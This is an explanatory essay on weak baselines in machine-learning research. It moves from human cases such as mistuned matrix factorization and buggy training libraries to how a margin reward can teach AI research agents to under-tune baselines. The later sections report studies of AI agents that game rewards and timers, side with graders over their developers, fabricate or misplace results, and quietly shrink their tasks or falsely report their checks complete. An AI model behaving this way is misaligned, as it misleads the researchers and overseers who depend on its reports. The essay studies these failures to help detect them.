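Rendle and colleagues list nine baseline scores from this literature, all from three papers that each introduced a competing method. Two of the scores, 0.8256 and 0.803, are for essentially the same technique under different names. They differ by 0.023, which is more than the new methods improved between 2013 and 2017 (0.018, from 0.7815 to 0.7634).

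They then set up the baselines themselves.

| Method | Score in earlier papers | Score from Rendle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix factorization | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorization | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| Bayesian version with extra techniques from 2008–2013 | none | 0.7485 |
| Best of the newer methods | 0.7634 | not run |

The plain Bayesian version, which had looked like one of the weakest methods, now scored better than every published result, though by a margin small enough to count as a tie. The version with the extra techniques led the published results by about 0.015, or roughly four years of the field's reported progress. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that the newer methods might also improve with more careful tuning, so their results undermine the published ranking but don't establish the correct one.

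The earlier authors had done what reviewers usually ask for. They used a public dataset and a simple, documented test and searched over hyperparameters, and many reported standard deviations. Statistical significance couldn't reveal the problem because it measures how much results vary within one setup. One paper reported the Bayesian method's score with a standard deviation of 0.0004, but the published score was off by about 0.056. Reproducibility doesn't help much either, since anyone who re-runs a badly configured baseline will get the same bad score.

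Rendle and colleagues tried only eight combinations of hyperparameters for standard matrix factorization, all at one model size, and then trained much larger models with the best combination. They chose the range to search based on what had worked in the Netflix Prize, an earlier contest on film ratings. Koren, one of the co-authors, had been on the winning team. Someone without that experience might have run far more trials in the wrong range, so the number of trials alone is an imperfect guide to how strong a baseline is.

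### Unsuitable evaluation settings

Even a correctly trained baseline can score low if the evaluation is a poor fit for it. This problem was at the center of a major dispute in 2025 over reinforcement learning for language models. Researchers in this area train a base model with rewards on mathematics problems and report how much its test score rises. The baseline is the same model before training, so it needs no tuning in the usual sense. But its score still depends on the wording of the prompt, the randomness in how the model picks words, the maximum answer length, and the program that extracts the final answer.

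Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the untrained model's score in seven widely shared papers of this kind with the score from the model's developer or from a standardized evaluation. In most of the papers that score was much too low, and in quite a few the trained model did worse than a properly evaluated untrained one.

The table below shows three results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The first two come from *Spurious Rewards*, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and with random ones. The third comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a smaller Qwen model on a single problem. The re-measured scores are from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025).

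| Training | Reported starting score | Re-measured starting score | Reported gain | Gain over the re-measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards | 49.4% | 64.3% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Random rewards | 49.4% | 64.3% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| One training example | 36.0% | 51.7% | 37.6 | 21.9 |

These corrections remove between 42% and 70% of the reported gains. But the last column mixes two evaluation setups, and a better setup might also raise the trained model's score, so that more of the gain would remain. Graphcore Research also pointed out in a summary of *Spurious Rewards* that the corrected starting score doesn't account for all of the gain. The two critiques aren't independent, because Prabhu worked on both.

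The criticized researchers have conceded part of the point. Wang and colleagues used the official evaluation code for the Qwen models rather than inventing an unusual test. They acknowledge that with some training examples the improvement may come mainly from correcting the format of the answers, and that this also explains a large part of the gain from a full training set. *Spurious Rewards* kept the 21.4-point figure in its conference version. But a follow-up by the same team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, found a meaningless prompt that raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as the random rewards had added.

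It is fairer to evaluate both models the same way. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) did this on MATH-500 and found that the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B largely disappeared once the untrained model answered without its chat template, the standard formatting placed around a question. Training had mostly taught the model to handle the template. Random rewards did little for a Llama model, or made it worse. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help Qwen. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the explanations include a quirk of the training algorithm, the strength of the model, and memorized test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

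Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the effect of the answer-finding program by itself. Models trained on mathematics learn to put their final answer in a typeset box, and some scoring programs look only there. Lyu gave multiple-choice questions outside mathematics to four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each pair consisting of an untrained model and a trained version of it, and scored the same outputs with different programs. The average gain from training was 22.5 points with programs copied from public code, but only 4.0 points with a program that accepted a clearly stated answer anywhere in the text. The untrained models had written many correct answers in places where the copied programs did not look.

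These weren't the numbers that the models' developers had published. Lyu wrote the prompts and chose which programs to apply to which tests. Formatting accounted for almost none of the gain for a 32-billion-parameter model trained by another method, or on ordinary mathematics problems, where the untrained models already used the box. So the effect of this fault can be very large, but it depends on the model and the test.

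An author who runs the baseline only once may also get an unlucky score. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that one model's score on AIME'24, a competition test with 30 questions, could vary by up to 15 points with the random seed. Changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, also shifted scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware shifted them by up to 8.

They re-tested published models with ten seeds on the small tests and with sampling settings tuned for each model. Most of the models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which had already been trained on a stronger model's solutions, showed no meaningful gain. The Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, were no better than their starting point. DeepScaleR did improve, from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME'24. Reinforcement learning also helped the plain base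 models. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, although the developer's own instruction-trained version of that model scored 82.9%. A comparison with only the base model leaves out that version, which someone choosing a training method would want to know about.

### Software bugs

A bug can weaken a baseline for many research groups at once. Developers often train problem-solving models in two stages. The model first imitates worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), then practises with rewards (reinforcement learning). In 2025 several groups proposed mixing the two stages and reported better results than the standard sequence. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that bugs in shared software had weakened the baselines behind many of these claims.

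The worst bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, it can process a batch of examples in small pieces, add up the corrections from each piece, and update the model once. Starting in September 2024, one memory-saving mode used only the corrections from the first piece. The program gave no error, and the model still learned, but less well. A smaller bug in another tool, OpenRLHF, gave every piece equal weight even when some contained far more text than others.

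Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs one at a time and averaged the results over six tests.

| Software | Score after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Weighting bug fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 |
| Both bugs fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate software without DeepSpeed | 53.8 |

The mixed methods ran on the separate software, so the DeepSpeed bug affected only the baselines. One group had also trained its baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than the other groups used, which lowered the baseline's score by about 5.5 points and accounted for most of the group's 7.6-point margin. Another group had copied its baseline scores from a paper affected by the bugs.

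With the bugs fixed, the standard sequence averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2 for the best published mixed method. With a Llama model, the standard sequence scored 43.7 and the best mixed method 21.5, although some of the published Llama results used a different prompt format. One mixed method still scored higher on tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9. Limozin and colleagues note that mixed training might further improve a properly fine-tuned model, a possibility none of the groups had tested. They also had to infer parts of two groups' setups from incomplete descriptions.

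A simpler mistake is to load the wrong file. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes a case that the team caught in its own work. The team had trained a model on several languages, then compared it with a slightly different version of the model from the one it had started with. Correcting the baseline cut the reported gain on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, from 40.00 points to 1.46. Almost all of the baseline scores had matched earlier records, so checking them didn't reveal the mistake. The team found it by looking at the logged location of the model file.

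### Why mistakes tend to favour the new method

The wrong file made the new model look better on some tests but worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where it turned a gain of 9.47 points into a small loss. Honest mistakes can go in either direction. But researchers look for a bug when their own method does badly and expect a baseline to do badly, so they are probably more likely to notice the mistakes that hurt their method.

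Publication then filters the results. Suppose a new method and its baseline are equally good, and honest setup errors shift each one's score up or down with a standard deviation of 1 point. Over all comparisons, the new method's average margin is zero. If authors publish only the comparisons it wins, the average published margin is 1.13 points. In those papers, the baseline's score is on average 0.56 points too low and the new method's 0.56 points too high.

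Other incentives have produced strong baselines. The Netflix Prize went to the team whose predictions had the lowest error, whether or not its methods were new, so contestants had good reason to keep improving plain matrix factorization. Its error fell from about 0.93 to below 0.90. Part of this drop reflects a slightly easier test set, but an improvement of even 0.01 could take a year in that contest. Rendle and colleagues point out that researchers get little credit for improving an old method, and think this is why the MovieLens baselines stayed weak for so long.

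Rewarding a research agent for beating a baseline can lead it to set up weak baselines, even if it never intends to. Its attempts will differ in how well they set up the baseline, partly by chance. If the reward is the margin over the baseline, attempts with weaker baselines will get higher rewards on average, and training will make the choices that weakened those baselines more likely.

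## What does a margin reward teach an agent that runs both sides of the comparison?

A research agent that runs both the new method and the baseline, and receives the margin as its reward, earns the most by giving the baseline no tuning at all. To see why, suppose that it has a budget of *B* tuning runs and spends *x* of them on the new method, which leaves *B* − *x* for the baseline. Write *f* and *g* for the expected scores of the new method and the baseline after a given number of runs. The reward is then

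*R*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − *g*(*B* − *x*)

More tuning raises a method's expected score or leaves it unchanged. Moving one run from the baseline to the new method therefore tends to raise *f*(*x*) and lower *g*(*B* − *x*), and both changes increase the reward. This holds at every split, so the agent's expected reward is highest at *x* = *B*.

In the toy example from the first section, the old method scores 70 untuned, 75 after ten runs and 76 after twenty, and the new method always scores one point more. With twenty runs available, the agent could do any of the following.

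| What the agent does | New method | Baseline | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the runs equally | 76 | 75 | 1 |
| Gives all 20 runs to the new method | 77 | 70 | 7 |
| Presents a copy of the old method as new and gives it all 20 runs | 76 | 70 | 6 |
| Gives all 20 runs to the new method and picks a bad setting for the baseline | 77 | 60 | 17 |

An agent that under-tunes the baseline earns six times as much reward for a useless copy of the old method as it would for a fair test of a real improvement. Under-tuning adds 6 points to its reward, of which 1 comes from giving the new method extra runs and 5 come from taking those runs away from the baseline. Scores flatten as tuning continues, so a baseline's first few runs raise its score far more than the last few runs raise the new method's.

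A separate budget for the baseline wouldn't remove the incentive to keep it weak. An agent with twenty runs reserved for the baseline does best to leave them unused, and if it must use them, it can try settings that are unlikely to work. Rewarding only the new method's score would remove the reason to choose bad settings, because a low baseline score would no longer raise the reward. The agent would still have no reason to use runs from a shared budget on the baseline.

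With a yes-or-no reward for winning, an agent that has found a real improvement gains nothing by weakening the baseline, because in this example the improvement already wins the fair test. A copy of the baseline only ties the fair test, but it wins if the agent leaves the baseline itself untuned. The agent can therefore earn the full reward on every task without ever finding an improvement.

### From incentive to habit

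The agent doesn't need to work out this algebra. Suppose it makes four attempts at the task during training, two with a real idea and two with a copy, and happens to tune the baseline properly in only one attempt of each kind. The last column shows each reward minus the group's average of 3.5, as in GRPO.

| Attempt | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Real idea, equal tuning | 1 | −2.5 |
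| Real idea, untuned baseline | 7 | +3.5 |
| Copy, equal tuning | 0 | −3.5 |
| Copy, untuned baseline | 6 | +2.5 |

Training makes the agent more likely to compare a copied method with an untuned baseline, and less likely to test a real improvement fairly. The agent also learns to prefer real ideas, but much more slowly than it learns to under-tune the baseline.

In the simplest case, where one adjustable number controls each choice, we can calculate how much more slowly the agent learns to pick real ideas than to under-tune the baseline. If the agent picks an option with probability *p*, and that option earns *d* points more on average than the alternative, the average push towards it is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. When both choices start at 50%, the push towards under-tuning is 1.5 and the push towards real ideas is 0.25. By the time the agent leaves the baseline untuned in 95% of its attempts, it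 picks the real idea over the copy in only 72%. A language model's weights don't control each choice separately, so these exact figures won't apply to one. But the reward still favours whichever choice changes the margin most, which was probably tuning in much of the published work described earlier.

### When subtracting a score changes the goal

As the first section explained, a policy-gradient baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the action being scored. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) shows where the proof fails when the baseline depends on the action. Such a baseline has to stay inside the sum over actions, which is then generally not zero. A baseline can still differ between tasks without changing the average update.

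Write *r*(*a*) for the new method's score when the agent takes action *a*, and *b*(*a*) for the baseline's score in the same attempt. The average update from a margin reward is

E[(*r*(*a*) − *b*(*a*)) ∇ log π(*a*)] = ∇E[*r*(*a*)] − ∇E[*b*(*a*)]

The term ∇E[*r*(*a*)] moves the weights towards a better new method, as intended, but −∇E[*b*(*a*)] moves them towards a worse baseline. The second term is zero if the baseline's score doesn't depend on what the agent does.

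In the toy example, let *p* be the probability that the agent leaves the baseline untuned instead of splitting the runs equally. The new method scores 76 + *p* on average and the baseline scores 75 − 5*p*, so the average reward is 1 + 6*p*. Five-sixths of the increase in reward from under-tuning comes from the unwanted drop in the baseline's score.

Some reinforcement-learning researchers use policy-gradient baselines that depend on the action because these can reduce noise further. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that these researchers must then add the missing term back, either by calculating it or by estimating it with little noise. A margin reward has no such correction. If a designer added one, the agent would in effect train on the new method's score alone, and the baseline would affect only the noise.

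The condition only rules out dependence on the agent's own action. *Off-OAB* (2024) proves that when an action has several independent parts, the number subtracted when scoring one part can depend on the others without causing bias. By the same reasoning, somebody else could tune the baseline. As long as their choices didn't respond to the agent's, the agent couldn't earn more by lowering the baseline's score.

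### Competing for pay

Economists have studied a similar problem among workers. If pay depends on how a worker compares with colleagues, the worker can get ahead by producing more or by making the colleagues produce less. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that firms can reduce uncooperative behavior by making pay more equal among the workers being compared. Better workers may resent this, but Lazear found that some equalizing is efficient. Irlenbusch and Harbring, in *Incentives in Tournaments with Endogenous Prize Selection*, describe the same incentive to sabotage rivals in tournaments, where agents compete for prizes, and note that sabotage is hard to observe in real life.

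The parallel with workplace sabotage is useful because it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to AI. Anyone who can influence both sides of a comparison can improve the result by strengthening their own side or weakening the other, and only the first helps the person offering the reward. But a weak baseline differs from sabotage in ways that mostly make it a harder problem.

*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) defines sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning. Under-tuning a baseline needn't be deliberate, and it isn't costly, because it frees up runs for the new method. A sabotaged colleague can also notice the damage, complain or retaliate, but only a reviewer, or an original inventor who happens to read the result, would defend a baseline.

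Lazear's remedy, equal pay, doesn't work here either. It works on workers because sabotage takes effort and may get them fired, so a smaller prize can make it not worthwhile. An agent that can weaken the baseline without effort or risk will do so for any prize. If a designer divides all the rewards in the toy example by ten, the four options earn 0.1, 0.7, 0.6 and 1.7, which leaves their order unchanged. Versions of GRPO that divide each reward by the spread of rewards in its group cancel the designer's division completely.

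Weakening a baseline also does a different kind of harm from sabotaging a colleague, which destroys some of the firm's output. The new method is as good as it was before, but the designer misjudges how good that is, and may go on to build on a useless method or train the agent to produce more like it.

### Which weak baselines would a reviewer catch?

The size of the incentive matters less if reviewers can easily spot a weakened baseline. This table lists ways of weakening a baseline, from easiest to hardest to spot. The order is a judgment based on the cases in the earlier sections, because nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers catch each one.

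| How the agent weakens the baseline | What a reviewer needs to catch it |
|---|---|
| An absurd setting | The list of settings, or any earlier score for the method |
| Fewer tuning runs | A complete log of the runs |
| An outdated rival | Good knowledge of the field |
| A narrow search range | New runs outside the range |
| A mismatched evaluation | The raw outputs and another way to score them |
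| A subtle bug | A separate implementation, or a very careful reading of the code |

Runs are easy to count if the environment logs them, although few human authors have published the count. A narrow search range is harder to spot, because few reviewers have the kind of experience that helped Rendle and colleagues decide where to look for good settings.

A mismatched evaluation can look fair because the agent scores both methods with the same program, as in Lyu's tests of trained and untrained models. Careful sabotage might closely resemble the DeepSpeed bug, which several research groups missed.

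Language models can review agents' work, but they still miss a lot. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built HackBench, a benchmark of 169 records of research agents at work, all containing cheating. The agents had cheated on their own in 41 records, and the team had inserted the cheating in the other 128. A typical record had 264 commands, and at least half of the records had no more than one cheating command. Models had to identify the cheating commands. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which falls both when a model misses cheating and when it flags a legitimate command.

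We may not learn much about weak baselines from that score. HackBench sorts cheating into eight types, including made-up results, tampering with the grader, and leaving out unfavorable results, but none of them covers a weakened baseline. The task is also poorly suited to detecting under-tuning, because a reviewer can point to a command that edits a grader but not to the tuning commands that an agent never ran.

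### What training experiments show

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they trained an agent on a margin, let it run the baseline itself, and measured how well it tuned that baseline. Whether such a reward produces under-tuning is therefore an open question.

Most published training avoids this setup. According to *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), the reward in current training of research agents comes from executing the agent's own solution. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), for example, uses the validation score itself. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does use a margin, but the agent can't influence the baseline. Its system, LM2LM, trains a model to propose changes to other language models. The gain from a proposal is the error of a fixed reference setup minus the error after the change.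 A proposal that repeats the reference setup earns little because it ranks below every valid new one.

LM2LM still shows how training can exploit errors in a reward. Testing all 25,600 proposals would have taken over a million hours of processor time, so a second language model, the predictor, estimated the gains from a small number of real experiments. As training went on, the agent drifted towards proposals that the predictor overrated. When the predictor had only a fixed set of experiments to learn from, it eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by regularly testing some of the top-rated proposals and giving the predictor the results.

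The closest evidence on comparisons comes from training models to write fast code for graphics processors. *CUDA-L1* (2025) rewarded an agent for speed-up, measured as the running time of a fixed reference program divided by the running time of the agent's program. The agent couldn't slow the reference down, but it made the comparison unfair through its own program. In 82 of 250 cases, it moved work to a part of the processor that the timer didn't cover, which produced an apparent 18-fold speed-up overall. It also shrank its own task, for example by processing smaller batches than the reference did.

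Reducing one's own workload is much like giving the baseline a harder task, as researchers did in many papers on fluid equations. The experiment shows that an agent trained with reinforcement learning can find unfair comparisons that the designers didn't plan for. It doesn't show that an agent would learn to under-tune the baseline, although that takes much less ingenuity than misleading a timer.

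Models also copy the old method in this kind of training. *Kevin* (2025) reports that small models often called the reference program instead of writing their own. This probably happened because the models could rarely write a correct program, so copies were often the only attempts that earned any reward, and training strongly reinforced them. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists the same trick among six kinds of cheating. A plain copy produces no real speed-up over a fixed reference, but it would look like a major improvement over an under-tuned baseline, as in the toy example.

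### Learning to side with the grader

An agent may know that its developers want a fair comparison, but that knowledge may not affect its behavior when the grader rewards something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested how OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaves in such conflicts, using saved copies from four stages of a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

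A model that acts to satisfy its grader usually behaves just like one that acts to help its developers, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the models believed. They used a language model to write thousands of fake articles, memos and similar documents about what various people and systems prefer. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If the model acts mainly to satisfy the grader, the two copies should behave very differently.

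In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tried harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code. During training, the models increasingly followed the grader instead of users or OpenAI's leadership, while their preference between users and leadership changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two.

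Cheating during training seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style on short tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

A margin reward creates the conflict that these experiments set up artificially. The developers want a strong baseline, but the grader gives a higher reward when the baseline is weak. The results suggest that long reinforcement learning could make an agent do what the grader rewards, even if it understands what the developers want. This is only indirect evidence, because none of the tasks involved a baseline. The results also come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, which Højmark and colleagues call quite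 different from automated AI research.

*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright et al., 2026) gives some idea of how far such habits might spread. The team trained a large Claude model on 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. It became willing to do serious harm for a reward, such as attacking outside computer systems in a simulation to steal an answer key. But it appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader, and the team found no evidence that it sabotaged research. An agent trained on margins might likewise run fair comparisons whenever nobody seemed to be scoring it. This would limit the damage but also let the agent pass an audit that didn't look like a graded task.

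### Could honesty and penalties outweigh the incentive?

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what an agent already does sometimes, and a model with good honesty training may almost never sabotage a baseline. In the simple model above, suppose that an agent picks a deliberately bad setting in one attempt out of 1,000 and earns 16 points more than usual. The push towards sabotage is about 0.016. If the same agent leaves the baseline untuned in 30% of its attempts, for 6 extra points, the push towards under-tuning is 1.26, about 80 times stronger. Honesty training could therefore work well against sabotage but do little about under-tuning, which doesn't require a lie. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent reported a 22.4% gain over a baseline that it had called almost certainly broken.

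Instructions not to cheat sometimes help. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely cheated when the task explicitly prohibited it, so they had to insert most of HackBench's examples. A small test on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, had more mixed results. An agent that was supposed to train a model cheated in all ten runs, and telling it not to just copy the reference model made no difference. Warning it that any cheating would lead to disqualification reduced this to three runs out of ten.

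Designers can also withhold the reward when an agent cheats. When Xiaomi trained its MiMo-V2.6 models, a grader set the reward to zero for any attempt it confirmed as cheating, and the team regularly audited the agent's work for new tricks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the share of confirmed cheating stayed below 2% throughout training, though this figure leaves out any cheating the grader missed.

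In the toy example, an agent that leaves the baseline untuned earns 7 points if it isn't caught and nothing if it is, while a fair test earns 1. Cheating therefore has the higher expected reward unless the grader catches more than 86% of it. A 20-point penalty for getting caught lowers that threshold to 22%, which seems much more achievable, but it would also punish agents that set up a weak baseline by honest mistake.

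Penalties may also push the agent towards exploits that are harder to detect. Suppose it gives each method ten runs but tunes the baseline over a poor range of settings, so that the baseline reaches only 71 and the margin is 5. If the grader catches this one time in ten, the agent still earns 2.5 points on average after the 20-point penalty, compared with 1 for a fair test. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, reports a similar problem with a benchmark for processor code. New exploits emerge after the developers fix the known ones, and they are often even harder to detect. Anthropic has also warned that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

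*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. An automated loop repeatedly rewrote the software around a research agent and chose among the versions using a different score from the one the agent tried to raise while working. The researchers then had successive versions speed up processor code and checked whether the gains survived when the code ran inside a full training program. Later versions cheated less on these tasks, although the selection score didn't measure cheating and the researchers couldn't tell which changes were responsible. Keeping the two scores separate may have helped, because a version that only inflated its own score had no advantage in the selection.

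The same approach could work for baselines if the separate score depended on how the new method performed against a strong baseline. Someone would first have to decide how much tuning makes a baseline strong enough, and the optimizer studies showed that even careful researchers can disagree about what a fair comparison is.

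## Do AI research agents already make unfair comparisons?

Audits of agent-run research have found that some agents never ran the baselines they reported, some chose outdated ones, and some re-ran their own method until it happened to score well. Far more often, an agent's paper didn't match the agent's own records. Nobody seems to have counted how often agents leave a baseline untuned, although a margin reward would encourage that behavior most.

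### Papers that don't match their records

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 13 computer science topics. Each agent wrote three papers per topic, 117 in all, choosing its own ideas and running its own experiments. An automated tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, scored each paper from its manuscript alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and results. Both reviews used the 0–10 scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Finally, two of the researchers checked each paper against its files.

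| Agent | Average score, manuscript only | Average score, with code and logs | Papers that didn't match their files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

When judged on the manuscript alone, Claude Code's papers scored about as well as an average human submission to ICLR in 2025 (5.42). When the code and logs were considered too, all three agents' scores fell, and none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference.

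Part of the fall may come from the change of reviewers. Codex gave the papers an average of 2.9, Claude Code 4.0 and Kimi Code 5.7. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, the average score would have risen when the files became available. A cleaner test would have had the same reviewers score each paper with and without its files.

The researchers' own checks are firmer evidence. They call the mismatches "fabricated results", but the category also covers papers that misdescribe a hyperparameter or claim a component missing from the code. Some claims were invented. The program for one Kimi Code paper produced its "results" by adding random variation to target scores written into the code in advance. A Claude Code paper claimed to cover 87 benchmarks when its files supported only 20.

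*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit with newer models, also found widespread mismatches. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15. They received the conditions in advance, had no time limit, and could return to their work up to five times. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, judged each submission four times.

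Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. The table shows why, and one submission can appear in several rows.

| Problem | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The agent claims work it didn't complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
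| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

The total depends on the judge. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents, and it graded its own submissions highest, passing 11 of 15 on integrity. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-graded 30 submissions with a model from another company, which passed twice as many as Astra had. Both judges ranked the OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight groups of agents in the same order, so Astra's lead may be real even if the pass mark is uncertain.

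Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers against the agents' files. Most of the unsupported numbers in this sample were probably misplaced rather than invented, since about four in five appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The rest had no source in the files, though an agent could have calculated some of them without saving the result.

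A misplaced number can distort a comparison between methods as much as an invented one. If an agent tunes a baseline well but copies its score from an early trial run, readers will still see a weak baseline. Simply searching the agent's files for the score won't catch this, because the score does appear there. In the labeled sample, such a search accepted between 87% and 95% of the misplaced numbers.

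Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the label on the stored result, then tests whether slightly different numbers would fit equally well. People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers that it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also correct, so an auditor who treated every uncertified number as false would be wrong more often than right.

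Older audits also reported high rates. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of 201 open-ended research tasks, found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the coding-agent cases it inspected. That figure is now mainly of historical interest. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the integrity check on none of its 15 papers, while the newer Opus 5.5 passed on four.

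### Missing and outdated baselines

All three agents in the 117-paper audit tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their own papers discussed newer ones. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many papers did this. They describe one Claude Code paper on data cleaning whose method closely resembled an existing one, ShapleyPipe, which the paper neither cited nor compared against. Reviewers gave the paper 5.33, well above Claude Code's average. They had access to the code and logs, but these don't reveal an existing method that the agent overlooked.

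Agents also planned comparisons that they didn't carry out. In 24% of the papers, the experiments didn't match the agent's plan or the finished paper, for instance because a planned baseline was missing from the code. This figure includes other omissions, so the share with missing baselines must be lower. Kimi Code also fabricated scores for baselines it had never run.

More computing power doesn't seem to solve this. Zhang and colleagues had Codex repeat the eight topics that needed graphics processors, using eight much faster processors instead of one. Its average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. They didn't report whether the baselines improved.

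In Lee and colleagues' study, the agent didn't meet the scientists' requirements for reproducing a baseline in at least 69 of the 135 submissions. The count doesn't separate baselines that never ran from those that ran but fell short. About half of the tasks were exploratory, such as finding where a method fails, so a poor baseline in those tasks wouldn't necessarily have made a new method look better.

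The strongest agents, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, were the only ones to pass the integrity check at all. They had no misreported baselines or misleading comparisons in 45 submissions, but in 21 of the 45 they failed the requirements on reproducing a baseline, which a sound comparison needs.

Some agents have made their comparisons easier. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found that in 21 the agent had reduced the task without permission, by running fewer experiments, choosing an easier comparison or narrowing the goal. In 58 of the 64, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. One model, Claude Fable 5, planned four experiments and then left them out of the program that launched its runs. It used the same incomplete list to check for missing results, so the check reported that all 41 runs were complete.

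### Untuned baselines

None of these audits gives the share of agent papers with an under-tuned baseline. Zhang and colleagues came closest, by telling their reviewers to check that each comparison used the same data and compute budget. They then combined the answers with repeated runs, error bars and several other matters into a single score for experimental rigor. Rigor was the lowest of the nine scores for every agent, but unfair tuning could explain much of that or almost none.

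Most integrity checks would miss an unfair comparison because they test only whether the paper matches the agent's files. If the agent runs the baseline once with default settings and reports the resulting score, the paper matches the files.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by an AI agent whose strength is uncertain. The team gave agents the research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, another leading conference, but not yet made public. One question was how to detect when new data differ from the data used to build a model for tables. The agent could ask a second model to review its drafts. It submitted its paper even though the final review criticized the paper for relying on the agent's own reimplementations of other methods, because beating those is weaker evidence than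 beating the released code.

The objection suggests that an AI reviewer can sometimes spot a comparison that needs checking, even when the agent doing the work leaves it unchanged. It doesn't show that these baselines were weak. A reimplementation can be as good as the original, though the one used in many metric-learning papers wasn't.

Another way to study agents' comparisons is to give them the baseline and see whether they still beat it. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built five tasks from award-winning or highlighted 2025 conference papers. They kept each paper's data, scoring program and baseline code but removed the new method. The agent received the baseline scores and a results table with blanks only for its own method, so it could complete the table without running a baseline.

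An agent based on GPT-5 beat the supplied baselines in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the original paper's method. It completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, and many of its failures came from poor planning, lost time or a full memory. The other 14 runs therefore don't show that its ideas were worse than the baselines.

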